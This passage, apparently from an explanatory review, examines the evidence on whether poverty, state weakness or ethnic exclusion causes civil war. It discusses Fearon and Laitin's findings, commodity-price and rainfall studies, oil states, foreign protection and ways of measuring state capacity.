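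The statistically insignificant fixed-effects estimate is weak evidence that income has no effect. Its 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from its p-value, runs roughly from 9 percent lower odds of civil war to 78 percent higher odds for each $1,000 less in income, which includes both zero effect and the original estimate of 41 percent higher odds. The estimate is imprecise because fixed effects discard a lot of information. A country that never had a civil war has no war years to compare with its peaceful ones, so the model drops it. This excludes more than half of the countries, and they are mostly the cases that a theory of why some countries avoid civil war needs to explain.

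Population is a weaker predictor in this test. Large countries have more civil wars than small ones, but Fearon and Laitin found no evidence that a country's risk rises as its population grows. Their argument that governments need more layers of officials to watch a larger population therefore rests on comparisons between countries.

Djankov and Reynal-Querol (2010), in *Poverty and Civil War*, argue that the link between poverty and civil war is spurious, because the same historical events shaped both. In their data the link disappears when they add country fixed effects. It also disappears in a comparison across countries between 1960 and 2000 when they control for each territory's population density in 1500 and its death rate among European settlers. Economists use settler deaths as an indirect measure of the institutions that colonisers left behind, reasoning that Europeans did not build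 institutions for themselves where they could not live. Djankov and Reynal-Querol found the same result in data going back to 1825.

Djankov and Reynal-Querol report that income stops predicting civil war once they control for colonial history. This is a strong objection to the claim that poverty causes civil war, but Fearon and Laitin mainly use income as a sign of state capacity. If colonial rule left some countries with weak states, and weak states then produced both poverty and war, income would predict war only until researchers controlled for the colonial past. However, colonial rule also left behind arbitrary borders and favoured ethnic groups, and the pattern would look the same if one of those caused the wars.

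The effect of income may also differ between regions. *Population Size, Per Capita Income, and the Risk of Civil War*, a working paper from a United Nations research institute, re-estimated the relationship with country and year fixed effects. The worldwide relationship no longer held, as Djankov and Reynal-Querol had found, but in sub-Saharan Africa lower income was still associated with a significantly higher risk of civil war. A worldwide average can therefore hide an effect in one region, and it would be unwise to apply the 41 percent figure to every country.

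### Incomes rose but wars kept starting

Fearon and Laitin also report a result that their theory does not explain. The income of the median country roughly doubled between 1950 and 1999. According to their model, this should have cut that country's odds of a new civil war by about 35 percent. Yet new wars began at about the same rate throughout the period. After controlling for income and the other characteristics, they found that the odds of an outbreak rose by about 2 percent a year, so a country in 1999 had more than two and a half times the odds of a similar country with the same income in 1950.

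They write that they do not know the reason, but they offer three conjectures: small arms may have become easier to get, knowledge of guerrilla methods may have spread, or growing inequality between countries may have left a group of persistently poor ones at risk.

The first two would at least be compatible with the weak-state account, which concerns the government's strength relative to the rebels. A police force that could have contained a rebellion in 1950 might fail against rebels with automatic rifles and foreign training. If so, the risk of war at a given income can change over time, and economic growth alone may not reduce the number of new wars if rebels are also becoming more capable.

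### War also makes countries poor

Civil war can lower income, because fighting destroys crops, roads and factories, and people with money tend to move it elsewhere. Low income and civil war could therefore be correlated even if poverty did not cause war. Fearon and Laitin guard against this by using each country's income from the year before, so that the income figure predates the outbreak.

This precaution doesn't fully solve the problem, because investors may leave when they expect a war, which would lower incomes before it starts. A country may also still be poor because of its last war when the next one begins. Fourteen of the wars in Fearon and Laitin's data started while another war was in progress in the same country.

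A better approach is to look for changes in income that the war could not have caused. Brückner and Ciccone used international commodity prices, which strongly affect incomes in sub-Saharan Africa. If the world price of coffee collapses, a coffee exporter becomes poorer, and a coming rebellion in that one country is unlikely to have caused the collapse. They found that slower income growth makes civil war more likely in countries without democratic institutions, but they found no such link in countries that have them.

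This is some of the best evidence that economic conditions affect the risk of war, and not just the reverse. But it concerns short-term changes in growth, whereas Fearon and Laitin's main result is about countries that are poor for decades. A slump also reduces both the government's revenue and what a recruit gives up by joining the rebels, so the evidence doesn't show whether poverty or state weakness is responsible. The result for democracies seems to conflict with Fearon and Laitin's finding that democracies have no fewer civil wars on average, but both could be true if democracy protects a country in a slump without making it safer in general.

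### Forecasting new wars

If low income is an important cause of civil war, it should help researchers forecast future wars. *The perils of policy by p-value* (Ward, Greenhill and Bakke, 2010) compared the statistical significance of the variables in two of the most influential models of civil war with how well those variables predicted it. The paper concluded that research on civil war had produced many statistically significant results but little accurate guidance about where the next war would begin. A variable can be highly significant and still add little to a forecast, because significance depends partly on the amount of data.

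Civil wars are hard to predict largely because new ones are rare. Only about 2 percent of country-years contain an outbreak, so a forecaster who always predicted peace would be right 98 percent of the time. The country at $573 had a yearly risk under 2 percent, and even a perfectly accurate estimate that low would not be a forecast of war. Because income changes slowly, it might show that a country will be vulnerable for the next thirty years, but it can't show in which of those years a war will start.

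The poor forecasts therefore limit the practical use of the claim that weak states are more vulnerable, but they do not refute it. A government that intervened in every country with a raised risk would usually be intervening in one where no war was coming. Even *The perils of policy by p-value* accepts income and population as the main factors in the field. It argues that researchers will struggle to say anything more specific until they routinely test their models on new data. Ward et al. (2013) present a model that predicts political conflicts month by month, up to six months ahead, and report that it forecast conflicts about as accurately as it reproduced those of the previous ten years.

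Forecasts are better at predicting whether a country will be in conflict at all. In 2010, researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) published a probability of conflict for every country up to 2050. PRIO's *Can We Predict Civil War?* checks those forecasts against what happened up to 2018. At a threshold of 50 percent, the model predicted 30 percent of the wars, with 0.6 percent false alarms. At a threshold of 30 percent, it predicted nearly 70 percent, with 3.5 percent false alarms. This is a good record, but it may be largely due to wars already under way in 2010, since a country at war this year is likely to be at war next year.

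### Conflicts in 2025

Fearon and Laitin's 2003 data end in 1999. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*, 2026) counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, more than in any year since 1946. Thirteen were wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths that year, the most since 1992. The total of 65 is not comparable with Fearon and Laitin's 25 civil wars in 1999, because Uppsala includes conflicts that kill as few as 25 people in a year.

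The recent rise has come from wars between states. Davies, Pettersson and colleagues (2025) counted 59 conflicts in 2023, two of them between states, and 61 in 2024, four of them between states. The breakdown in OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) gives 65 conflicts in 2025, eight of them between states. That leaves 57 conflicts inside states in each of the three years. The exact match may be partly luck, as the figures come from different editions of the data, but conflict inside states seems to have stayed at a high level without growing.

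*Conflict trends* (Rustad 2026) finds that all 65 conflicts took place in just 35 countries. Myanmar and Israel had five each, according to PRIO, and Afghanistan, Cameroon, Mali, Nigeria and Pakistan had more than one. Most of these countries are poor, as the 2003 model would predict. Israel is not, but two of its opponents in 2025, Iran and Syria, were states rather than rebels.

Between 1945 and 1999, civil wars killed about five times as many people as wars between states. In 2025, however, the war between Russia and Ukraine alone accounted for about 62 percent of all battle deaths. A theory of insurgency therefore now applies to most of the world's armed conflicts but not to most battle deaths.

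## Is the cause state weakness, poverty or political exclusion?

Civil wars start more often in poor countries, but several causes could explain this, and each suggests a different remedy. If men join rebellions because other work pays too little, creating jobs should help. Fearon and Laitin think a competent, well-financed government matters more than economic growth, so they recommend programmes that make soldiers and police answerable to the law. If wars start because governments keep some ethnic groups out of power, neither jobs nor better police would remove the cause.

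### Three ways income could matter

Fearon and Laitin list three reasons to expect fewer civil wars in richer countries. Richer governments can pay for better police, soldiers and officials. Richer countries also have more roads, and their central administration reaches further into rural life. Finally, their young men give up more income if they become guerrillas. The first two reasons concern state strength, and the third is the explanation Collier and Hoeffler favour. All three predict more wars in poor countries, so the income coefficient can't distinguish between them. Fearon and Laitin concede that measures that would do so are hard to find, and say only that they believe state strength is the better explanation.

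Fearon and Laitin have some evidence that poor countries have more civil wars because their states are weak, rather than because recruits are cheap. If cheap recruits were the main reason, the share of young men in the population and the share of boys in secondary school should predict war well, because both are more closely tied to the supply of recruits than national income is. Both predicted war less well than income did. But poor countries also have more young men and fewer boys in school, so it is hard to separate these measures from income in a regression, and school enrolment is a poor guide to what a farm labourer earns. Fearon and Laitin call this evidence consistent with their view but not definitive.

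### Why poverty alone may not cause rebellion

People with little to lose might seem readier to rebel, but in a poor country there is also less to win. Let Y be income per head, and let a worker earn wY, so that w is the wage as a fraction of average income. A rebel whose side wins receives sY from the revenue of the captured state, and p is the chance of winning. Rebellion pays if

psY > wY

Both sides contain Y, so it cancels, leaving

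ps > w

Suppose that w is 0.8, p is 0.1 and s is 9. In a country with an income of $600 per head, rebelling is worth $540 on average and working is worth $480. In a country with an income of $9,000 per head, the figures are $8,100 and $7,200. Rebelling is worth 12.5% more than working in both countries. These numbers are invented, but with the same w, p and s the percentage would be the same at any income.

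Blattman and Miguel credit James Fearon with noting that income may have no effect on conflict if the state draws all its revenue from taxes on citizens' incomes. In that case, poverty would have to affect conflict in some other way.

The weak-state account supplies one through the risk of being caught. Suppose that the police catch a share d of the rebels, who then receive nothing. Rebellion now pays only if

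(1 − d)ps > w

In the example, rebelling is worth less than the wage once the police catch more than 11 percent of rebels (1 − 0.8/0.9). If rich governments catch more than that and poor governments catch fewer, only the poor countries will have rebellions, even though Y still cancels. A better army has a similar effect by lowering p. If the chance of victory falls from 10 to 8 percent, rebelling is worth only 0.72Y, which is less than the wage even if nobody is caught.

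Poverty can also matter because of what the state is worth. Suppose that a winner also receives an amount R from oil or foreign aid, which does not depend on what citizens earn. Leaving out the risk of capture, rebellion pays if p(sY + R) > wY, or

pR/Y > w − ps

A lower income (Y) makes the left side of the inequality larger, so a fixed amount of oil money tempts people more where they earn little. If w is 0.8, p is 0.1, s is 7 and R is $1,000, rebellion is worthwhile only where income is below $1,000 per head. In this model, poor countries have more rebellions even if their police are no worse.

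The cancellation also fails if people close to starvation weigh gains and losses differently from comfortable people. But this could make them either more or less likely to rebel, since a hungry man might take the gamble or refuse to leave his field.

A bad year affects the choice to rebel differently from permanent poverty. Suppose that ps is 0.9 and w is 0.95, so that working is slightly better than rebelling. If a drought cuts wages by a tenth for one year, working is worth only 0.855Y that year. Rebelling is then the better choice, because the rewards of victory would last for many years and have barely changed. *Economic Shocks and Civil War* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2009) concludes from a formal model that the low wages people give up to fight can explain why wars follow bad years but not why poor countries have more wars. Evidence that droughts cause fighting therefore does not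 show that poverty does.

Hardship may reduce guerrilla warfare even if it produces more rebels. In the model in *Rebel tactics*, leaders use guerrilla methods when they think they can fight the government but can't mobilise many people. If economic opportunities are poor and the rebels seem capable, enough people join for the leaders to fight a conventional war instead.

### Roads and telephones against the incomes of the poorest

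Holtermann (2012), in *Explaining the Development–Civil War Relationship*, measured state reach and poverty separately for 133 countries between 1989 and 2006, which makes it possible to compare them as explanations. He measured reach by the density of roads and telephones and the share of people living in towns, and poverty by the average income of the poorest tenth of the population. This income is closer than income per head to what a likely recruit would give up by joining an insurgency.

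Low state reach distinguished countries with civil wars from other countries better than deep poverty did. The link between income per head and civil war disappeared when Holtermann controlled for state reach but remained strong when he controlled for poverty. The weak-state account predicts both results.

In Holtermann's explanation, state reach also affects recruitment. Where the government is absent, rebels can take control of remote settlements and persuade, threaten, organise and reward the people there. Low wages may make this easier, but rebels who already control a village may be able to recruit without them. If he is right, a shortage of police leads to more recruits as well as fewer arrests, and some of the apparent effect of poverty on recruitment is due to the government's absence.

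However, roads and telephones also reflect income. A road brings police to a village, but it also lets farmers sell their crops, which raises the income they would give up by rebelling. Households buy telephones when they can afford them. Governments in poor countries also know little about what their poorest citizens earn. If the figures for the poorest tenth are less accurate than the figures for roads, roads will tend to predict war better even if poverty matters just as much. Holtermann's test therefore supports the view that rebels benefit from the state's limited reach over the view that poor people are easier to recruit, but less strongly than the disappearing income effect suggests.

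### Bad harvests

Studies that use changes in the weather avoid some of these problems because rebels cannot affect the weather. Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, studied 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. Only about 1 percent of cropland in the median African country was irrigated, so less rain meant slower economic growth. Using a method called instrumental variables, they estimated how much of each country's growth came from changes in rainfall, then tested whether that part of growth predicted conflict.

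They found that a fall in growth of five percentage points raised the chance of conflict in the following year by more than 12 percentage points. Such falls were common, and the usual chance of conflict in their data was 27 percent. They counted any conflict with at least 25 battle deaths a year, whether new or continuing, so the result is not only about the outbreak of large civil wars.

A bad harvest, like any slump, could either help rebels recruit or weaken the army. The speed of the effect suggests that recruitment matters more, because a farm worker loses his income at once, while a government can usually keep its police stations open through one bad year. Miguel and his co-authors consider the two explanations complementary. In their view, poor young men chose between fighting and working in African states with limited ability to repress rebellion, and a slump made more of them available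 to armed groups.

They also found that a slump had about the same effect in richer, more democratic, more ethnically diverse and more mountainous African countries. If weak policing turned hardship into war, we might expect slumps to have a larger effect in mountainous countries, where rebels could hide. But the comparison includes only African countries, most of which were poor, so it can't show what a slump would do in a state with strong police.

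Miguel and his co-authors measured rainfall by its percentage change from the year before, so an ordinary year after a very wet one registers as a sharp fall. If a country gets 1,400 millimetres one year and its usual 1,000 the next, rainfall has dropped by 29 percent without any drought. In *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict: A Comment*, Ciccone attributes their result to unusually high rainfall two years before a conflict, not to low rainfall just before it. This weakens the study as evidence that droughts start wars, although other evidence also links falling incomes to conflict.

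### Coffee prices and oil prices

World prices for exports offer another test, because they affect wages and government revenue differently depending on the product. Growing coffee takes many workers, so a higher coffee price raises wages. Producing oil takes few, so a higher oil price mostly enriches whoever controls the wells or the government. Ernesto and Pedro Dal Bó, whose model Blattman and Miguel describe, predict that higher prices for labour-intensive products reduce conflict, while higher prices for capital-intensive ones increase it.

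Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas (2013) tested this idea on Colombian municipalities in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*. When coffee prices fell sharply in the 1990s, wages fell and violence rose more in municipalities that grew more coffee. When oil prices rose, local government revenue and violence both rose in the oil region. The extra money there seems to have attracted violence instead of paying for protection. All the municipalities had the same national government and army, so differences between countries cannot explain these results.

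Samuel Bazzi and Christopher Blattman's *Economic Shocks and Conflict* (2014), which compared whole countries, found instead that changes in export prices had no effect on whether new conflicts began. Wars already under way, however, tended to become somewhat shorter and less deadly when prices rose. This suggests that the conditions that start a war may differ from those that keep it going. It is also evidence against the idea that higher state revenue tempts rebels to seize the government.

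Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, re-examined Bazzi and Blattman's data, which cover 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007. Researchers measure how much a country gains when world prices rise with an index that weights each product's price by its share of the country's exports. Bazzi and Blattman updated these weights over time. Ciccone objects that their index therefore also reflects changes in what a country produces, which a coming war might cause. For example, if coffee growers cut back because they expect fighting, coffee's weight falls even if its world price hasn't changed.

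Ciccone therefore kept the weights fixed. He found that a one-standard-deviation rise in agricultural prices reduced the likelihood of a new civil war by about 30 percent. With changing weights, the estimates were generally less than half as large and not statistically significant. The conclusion depends on the choice of weights, but fixed weights seem better here because they isolate changes in world prices.

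Other studies support Ciccone's result for agriculture. He cites Blair and colleagues' (2021) review of natural experiments, which concluded that higher agricultural prices reduce armed conflict in the regions that produce the crops, while higher oil and gas prices increase it. Governments tax both kinds of exports, so the difference in wages can explain these opposite effects, but extra revenue cannot.

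These studies are good evidence that falling incomes help cause fighting in the short term. But a government can't build a competent administration in one year of high coffee prices, so a study of yearly price changes will mostly miss the benefits of having one.

### Oil states

Oil exporters have weaker administrations than their income would suggest, so they help separate the effects of poverty and state weakness. Fearon and Laitin estimate that an otherwise median country has a 21 percent chance of civil war over a decade if it earns at least a third of its export revenue from fuel, compared with 10 percent if it doesn't. They attribute the difference partly to the weaker administration of oil states and partly to the value of controlling the state.

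Fearon (2005), in *Primary Commodity Exports and Civil War*, looked for evidence of this weakness in investors' ratings, from 0 to 10, of how reliably governments in 115 countries kept their contracts. At a given level of income, each additional percentage point of exports that came from fuel lowered the rating by 0.014. A country with 80 percent of its exports in fuel would score about 1.1 points lower than an otherwise similar country with none. In the same regression, having a little less than half the income (exp(−1.12/1.429) = 0.46) would lower a country's score by the same amount.

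However, investors' ratings are only loosely connected with rural policing. A government may cheat a foreign oil company and still know who lives in each village. Fearon's result supports the claim that oil states are less reliable than other states at the same income, but it does not show that rebels can hide in them more easily.

Rebels might also pay for a war by stealing oil or taxing crops, as Collier and Hoeffler's argument about finance suggests. In their data, countries that depended more on exports of primary commodities, such as oil and crops, had more civil wars. But their analysis left out 27 of the 79 wars on their list because other data were missing. When Fearon estimated the missing values, the effect shrank. Moving from the tenth to the ninetieth percentile of dependence on these exports raised the five-year risk of civil war from 1.1 to 11 percent in Collier and Hoeffler's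 analysis, but from 2.3 to 7.4 percent in Fearon's. When he also analysed the data by single years instead of five-year periods, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

Fearon also doubts the finance explanation because rebels can rarely sell oil or coffee on a large scale, which requires control of ports and a national distribution system. He cites Michael Ross, who examined 13 civil wars in which natural resources were especially likely to have played a part and found none in which looted oil or legal crops had paid for starting the rebellion. In one of the 13, the Republic of Congo in 1997, rebels had raised money by selling rights to oil they did not yet control. Diamonds and drugs are easier for rebels to sell, but Collier and Hoeffler's export measure did not include them.

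Average income may also be a misleading measure of how cheaply rebels can recruit in oil states. If oil money goes to a small elite, most young men may earn very little, and rebels can recruit them more cheaply than in other countries with the same income per head. Oil states would then have more wars than a regression predicts from their average income, even if their police were no weaker, so the jump from 10 to 21 percent does not rule out the recruitment explanation.

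The location of the oil also matters. Ciccone cites research by Andersen and colleagues (2022) on 132 countries, which found that rising oil prices increased conflict in countries rich in onshore oil but reduced it in countries rich in offshore oil. Both kinds of revenue should free a government from the need to tax its citizens. The difference makes more sense if rebels want territory they can seize, since wells on land are easier to capture than platforms at sea. But a weak administration develops over decades, so a study of price changes cannot rule out that both kinds of oil weaken the state in the long run.

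### Countries with a foreign protector

A foreign army can make a government much harder to overthrow without making the country richer. Fearon and Laitin looked at two groups of countries with such protection. Soviet policy towards Eastern Europe, later known as the Brezhnev doctrine, was to send troops to keep communist governments in power. France gave similar support to most of its former colonies in sub-Saharan Africa.

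The countries of the Soviet bloc had no civil wars in Fearon and Laitin's data before 1991. A logit model cannot estimate an effect for a group with no wars, because a larger reduction in the odds always fits the data better. Fearon and Laitin therefore could not add a separate term for the bloc to their regressions, and instead noted that its record was consistent with their argument.

The six Soviet satellites had no civil wars in 45 years, but income alone could account for much of that record. If each had the median country's yearly risk of 1.16 percent, the chance of no civil war in those roughly 270 country-years would be about 4 percent. The satellites were richer than the median country, though, and if their risk was half as high, they had about a 21 percent chance of avoiding civil war without any Soviet protection.

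If the satellites were unusually peaceful, the main reason may be that rebels expected Soviet troops to defeat them even if they beat their own government, or that secret police and party organisations found rebels before they could organise. Fearon and Laitin suggest that foreign support may have mattered at least as much as the structure of communist parties.

Foreign support does not easily explain why Yugoslavia stayed peaceful for so long. It broke with Moscow in 1948 and had no Soviet guarantee, but avoided civil war until 1991. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia also avoided civil war after the Soviet guarantee ended. These cases suggest that domestic government, income or a lack of would-be rebels kept some communist countries peaceful.

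Soviet power also failed to prevent four outbreaks inside the Soviet Union in 1946, by Fearon and Laitin's count, one in Ukraine and three in the Baltic region. The Soviet state had only recently retaken these territories from Germany, and its officials may not yet have known who the local rebels were. It had a powerful army available in each case, so the outbreaks fit the view that a state needs time and local information, as well as troops, to prevent an insurgency.

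The foreign-support explanation looks better in former French Africa. Before 1990 the former French colonies had 0.65 civil war outbreaks per 100 country-years, against 2.4 in the rest of the region. At the higher rate they would have had about 11 outbreaks instead of three. Two of the three began in 1989, in Senegal and Mali, when the French government was starting to support democratic reforms and had become less certain to protect existing rulers. The timing fits the explanation, but two outbreaks could easily fall in the same year by chance.

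French troops knew little about who was organising a rebellion in a distant village, so they probably did not prevent wars mainly by catching rebels, but they could stop rebels from taking the capital. In the earlier formula, France probably lowered p, the chance of victory, more than it raised d, the chance of capture. If so, the French record shows that a strong protector can discourage rebellion, but it does not support the more specific claim that wars start where the state cannot find its enemies.

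### Groups kept out of power

Fearon and Laitin's results seem to show that ethnic politics does little to explain civil war. In their data, a relatively rich but very diverse country had about a 5 percent chance of civil war over five years, while a poor and homogeneous one had about a 15 percent chance. They also tested the theory that a permanent ethnic majority is especially threatening to a sizeable minority. Countries with one ethnic majority and one sizeable minority were no more likely to have a civil war.

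But a country's diversity does not show who governs it. Two countries could each have three ethnic groups of equal size, with ministers and generals from all three groups in one country and a single group holding every important post in the other. Fearon and Laitin's measure, the chance that two people picked at random belong to different groups, would be 67 percent in both. If exclusion from power causes rebellion, this measure would not detect it.

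Lars-Erik Cederman, Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min (2010) made this objection in *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* They assembled data on which ethnic groups had access to executive power in each country since 1946, and compared groups as well as whole countries. Groups with less access to power were more likely to fight the government, especially if they had recently lost power. Larger groups and groups with a history of conflict were also more likely to rebel.

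Fearon and Laitin did record whether a state refused official recognition to a language spoken by at least 5 percent of its people, and whether it favoured one religion or restricted others. Neither kind of discrimination was associated with more civil wars, even among countries with sizeable minorities, and states that denied recognition to minority languages had slightly fewer. But a government can recognise a group's language and still keep its members out of the cabinet and the officer corps, so these results do not refute Cederman, Wimmer and Min.

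Exclusion and rebellion could also be correlated because governments keep groups out of power when they already expect them to rebel. *Who Inherits the State?* (2016), by Julian Wucherpfennig, Philipp Hunziker and Cederman, addresses this problem by estimating the effect of exclusion from differences between French and British colonial rule that affected which groups held power after independence. It still finds that exclusion made conflict more likely. The method assumes that colonial policy affected later conflict only through access to power, which is hard to verify, but the result makes it less likely that fear of rebellion explains the whole correlation.

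Cederman, Nils Weidmann and Kristian Gleditsch (2011) extended the argument to wealth. They found that in highly unequal countries, groups much poorer or much richer than the national average fought more often than groups near it. Cheap recruitment would explain why the poorer groups fought, but not why the richer ones did. Richer groups may resent paying for the rest of the country and may also be better able to afford a war.

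Fearon and Laitin reply to such arguments that grievances are too common to distinguish the countries and years that have civil wars from those that don't. To use invented numbers, suppose an ethnic group that shares power has a 0.2 percent chance of rebelling in a given year and an excluded group has a 0.6 percent chance. Exclusion would triple the risk, but 994 of every 1,000 excluded groups would still not rebel that year. Knowing only which groups were excluded would therefore be little help in predicting where the next war would start.

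The same is true of low income. Many countries are poor, and even the country at the tenth percentile of income has a yearly risk below 2 percent. If a common condition cannot be an important cause of a rare event, then poverty and state weakness cannot be important causes either. A fair comparison would measure how much each condition raises the risk, and the evidence on excluded groups suggests that exclusion raises it substantially.

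Fearon and Laitin's better argument is that an insurgency needs few people. If 500 to 2,000 fighters are enough, the average level of grievance in a group of several million may not matter much, because almost any large group will contain that many angry people. They also point out that wars create grievances, often because rebels provoke the government into harsh reprisals, so hatred during a war is poor evidence of what started it. But neither argument explains why groups that have recently lost power are more likely to fight. Those groups may have a new grievance, and they may include dismissed officers who know how to organise an armed force.

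State weakness can itself lead to exclusion. Blattman and Miguel describe a model by Ernesto Dal Bó and Robert Powell in which a government may avoid sharing power with its challengers because a place in government would help them attack it later. Strong courts and legislatures could make power-sharing safer by enforcing the agreement. Without them, a government may keep its rivals out even if it wants to avoid war. Controlling for exclusion would then hide part of the effect of weak institutions.

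Exclusion can also weaken the state. A government that employs nobody from an ethnic group will have few officials who speak its language or know its villages, and people may be less willing to give information to a police force made up of outsiders. The state's low reach in such a region would result partly from ethnic politics, and a regression that attributes all of its effect to weak administration would understate the importance of exclusion.

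An insurgency began in Northern Ireland even though the British state was rich and well organised. Catholics had been largely excluded from the provincial government for half a century before the violence began in the late 1960s. Neither poverty by international standards nor a generally weak state can explain why the war started, although British forces lacked local knowledge in its early years. The conflict killed about 3,500 people in thirty years, fewer than many civil wars in poor countries, perhaps partly because of Britain's money, police and courts.

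## What happens when state capacity is measured directly?

Fearon and Laitin used income as a proxy for state weakness because they had no good direct measure of it. Measuring it directly requires a definition of a weak state that doesn't mention insurgency, which is difficult to write.

Kocher (2010), in *State Capacity as a Conceptual Variable*, argues that many explanations that attribute civil war to state weakness are circular. His example is the claim that an insurgency broke out in Afghanistan in 2006 because the Afghan state had little capacity. A capacity is always a capacity to do something, and here that must be to prevent insurgencies. The claim then means only that an insurgency broke out because the state was unable to prevent one, which is true of every insurgency.

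Kocher compares this to a joke in a Molière play, in which a candidate for a medical degree explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Fearon and Laitin give more detail, describing weak states as financially, organisationally and politically weak, but Kocher replies that a state is a political and bureaucratic organisation, so the description repeats the claim in other words.

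Researchers can avoid a circular argument by measuring state capacity before a war, using something other than the absence of war. If a researcher counts police officers in 2001 and finds that countries with few of them had more insurgencies by 2006, the result is not true by definition, because the data could have shown the opposite. Kocher accepts this approach, and he does not object to international relations scholars measuring power by counting soldiers, tanks and ships, since a country with many tanks can still lose.

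Income passes this test too. Fearon and Laitin used income from the year before each outbreak, and its definition doesn't depend on whether a country is at peace. Their finding that poor countries have more civil wars is therefore not circular. Kocher's objection applies to their next step, where they attribute the finding to state capacity. He warns that if researchers can call anything that predicts war an indicator of capacity, no evidence could count against the theory.

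He finds at least five meanings of "strong state" in the literature and recommends testing each separately.

| A strong state is one with | Signs of weakness | Why weakness might lead to war |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised rule | Regions with their own taxes and legislatures, or territory cut off by water | Separatists can take over a regional government that already exists, as in Yugoslavia |
| Money | Little revenue or credit | The government cannot pay for its policies |
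| Professional officials | Officials who treat their posts as private property or favour relatives | Control of the state becomes a prize worth fighting for |
| Few constraints on its rulers | Many people who can veto a decision | The government is slow to act and less free to repress |
| Military and police strength | Few soldiers, police or weapons | Challengers are not deterred or quickly defeated |

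A state can be strong in one sense and weak in another. The socialist states of the twentieth century had powerful security forces and few constraints on their rulers, but they had less money than the industrial democracies. Most of those democracies constrain their rulers heavily. One kind of strength may even be dangerous without another. Kocher suggests that a country with a large army and unprofessional officers may be more prone to civil war than a country with no army.

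### What the usual measures leave out

Many researchers measure state capacity by tax revenue as a share of national income. Collecting taxes takes administrative and coercive capacity, so a government that collects a lot can probably do other things too. But a capable government may choose to keep taxes low, and Hanson and Sigman point out that among capable governments the tax share reflects policy more than ability.

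The type of tax also matters. Suppose two governments each collect 15 percent of national income, one from customs duties at a single port and the other from a tax on earnings. The first has to control a harbour, while the second has to know what people earn in every district, which is much closer to the knowledge a government needs to find rebels.

Another approach is to ask experts. The International Country Risk Guide rates each country's bureaucracy from 0 to 4, partly on whether officials are independent of political pressure and how the government recruits and trains them. These ratings begin in 1984, so they cannot be used to test the weak-state account for the first 39 of the 55 years in Fearon and Laitin's data. In *The State Capacity Dataset*, the documentation for their index, Hanson and Sigman warn that an expert's opinion of a bureaucracy may depend on how fast the economy has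 grown. An expert who hears of unrest in a country's provinces may likewise give its bureaucracy a lower rating, which would then predict war partly because it already reflects news of the war.

Military spending and troop numbers are easier to count, but a government may have a large army because it is already fighting or expects to, and some countries keep order with hardly any army. Police numbers are also a poor guide to capacity. Across 1,569 country-years, Hanson and Sigman found almost no correlation (0.03) between police officers per head and their overall index of capacity. They suggest that weak governments may hire more police because they are weak, or that training and organisation matter more than numbers. This result is awkward for the weak-state account, which is largely about policing, because police numbers are the most obvious measure of policing.

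Census data come closer to what Fearon and Laitin had in mind. Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang (2017) measured legibility by how often the ages people report in censuses end in zero or five. If everybody reported their age correctly, about a fifth of ages would end in one of those digits. If half do, many people probably seldom deal with officials who ask for their age. This measure doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the government. However, it exists for only 345 country-years in 112 countries, and 31 of those countries appear just once, so researchers often can't tell whether legibility was falling before a war began. Even a government that scores well on this measure may not know who is feeding the guerrillas.

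### One capacity or several?

If each measure is flawed, combining them may help, provided they measure the same thing. *Measuring state capacity* (Hendrix, 2010) tested whether 15 measures from the literature on civil conflict do so. It used factor analysis, which looks for a few unobserved factors that could explain why measured quantities rise and fall together. Three factors accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation in the measures.

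The first factor, which Hendrix calls rational legality, captures bureaucratic and administrative quality. The second combines autocracy with reliance on income such as oil revenue, and the third reflects rule through personal favours. Neither the second nor the third corresponds to a capacity that theorists had proposed. The analysis also didn't produce a separate military factor. According to Hanson and Sigman, military spending varied largely with bureaucratic quality. Hendrix recommends that researchers use surveys of bureaucratic quality and measures of tax capacity.

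Hanson and Sigman went further and built a single index from 21 indicators, covering 1960 to 2015. They assume that each indicator depends on a country's unobserved capacity:

x = c + λy + e

Here x is a country's score on one indicator in one year, and y is its capacity in that year. λ (lambda) measures how strongly the two are connected, c is a constant, and e is everything else that affects the indicator. All 21 equations share the same y, so the model can estimate it even when some indicators are missing. The median country-year has 12 of the 21.

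Hanson and Sigman expected the three capacities to be interlinked, and they tested whether the data could separate them. They fitted the model with a simulation run from several starting points, which should all lead to the same answer. The runs consistently agreed when the model had one underlying dimension but typically disagreed when it had two or three, so they published a single index. That index is much more closely related to some of its component measures than to others.

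| Indicator | Correlation with the index |
|---|---|
| World Bank score for official statistics | 0.83 |
| Expert rating of bureaucratic quality | 0.81 |
| Military spending per head | 0.70 |
| Tax revenue as a share of GDP | 0.66 |
| Income tax as a share of tax revenue | 0.57 |
| Military personnel per head | 0.26 |
| Trade taxes as a share of tax revenue | −0.67 |

Hanson and Sigman conclude that the three capacities are distinct ideas but develop together in practice. But eight of the 21 indicators are expert ratings from just three organisations. If raters who admire a country's civil service also tend to rate its courts and tax offices highly, the indicators will be more closely correlated than the capacities themselves.

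One check on the index did not rely on expert opinion. For an earlier study, economists had posted ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries and recorded how many came back, which was about 60 percent. Hanson and Sigman found that, at the same income per head, a country one point higher on their index (slightly more than a standard deviation) returned about 21 percentage points more of its letters and returned them 69 days sooner. Once capacity was in the model, income made no statistically significant difference to the share returned. The index therefore contains information about how well officials work that income does not. Returning letters is different from policing, but both depend on minor officials following instructions when their superiors aren't watching.

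Kocher's objection still applies to two of the index's components, the share of territory that the state controls and a rating of its monopoly on force. Both fall when rebels seize a province, whatever the quality of the government. Somalia, Libya, Syria and Iraq were among the countries whose scores fell most between 1975 and 2015, and all four had wars in that period. A researcher who uses the index to explain civil war must therefore take each country's score from well before the war.

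### Belarus in 2009

How strong a state appears can depend heavily on the measure used. Vaccaro (2021), in *On the Measurement of State Capacity*, put seven popular measures on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared the scores for 2009. Belarus scored 0.84 on the State Fragility Index, where a high score here means a strong state, and 0.13 on a measure of how impartially officials apply the law. Part of the gap arises because the fragility index gives most countries high scores. But Morocco scored 0.76 and 0.25 on the same two measures, so Belarus ranked above Morocco on the first and below it on the second.

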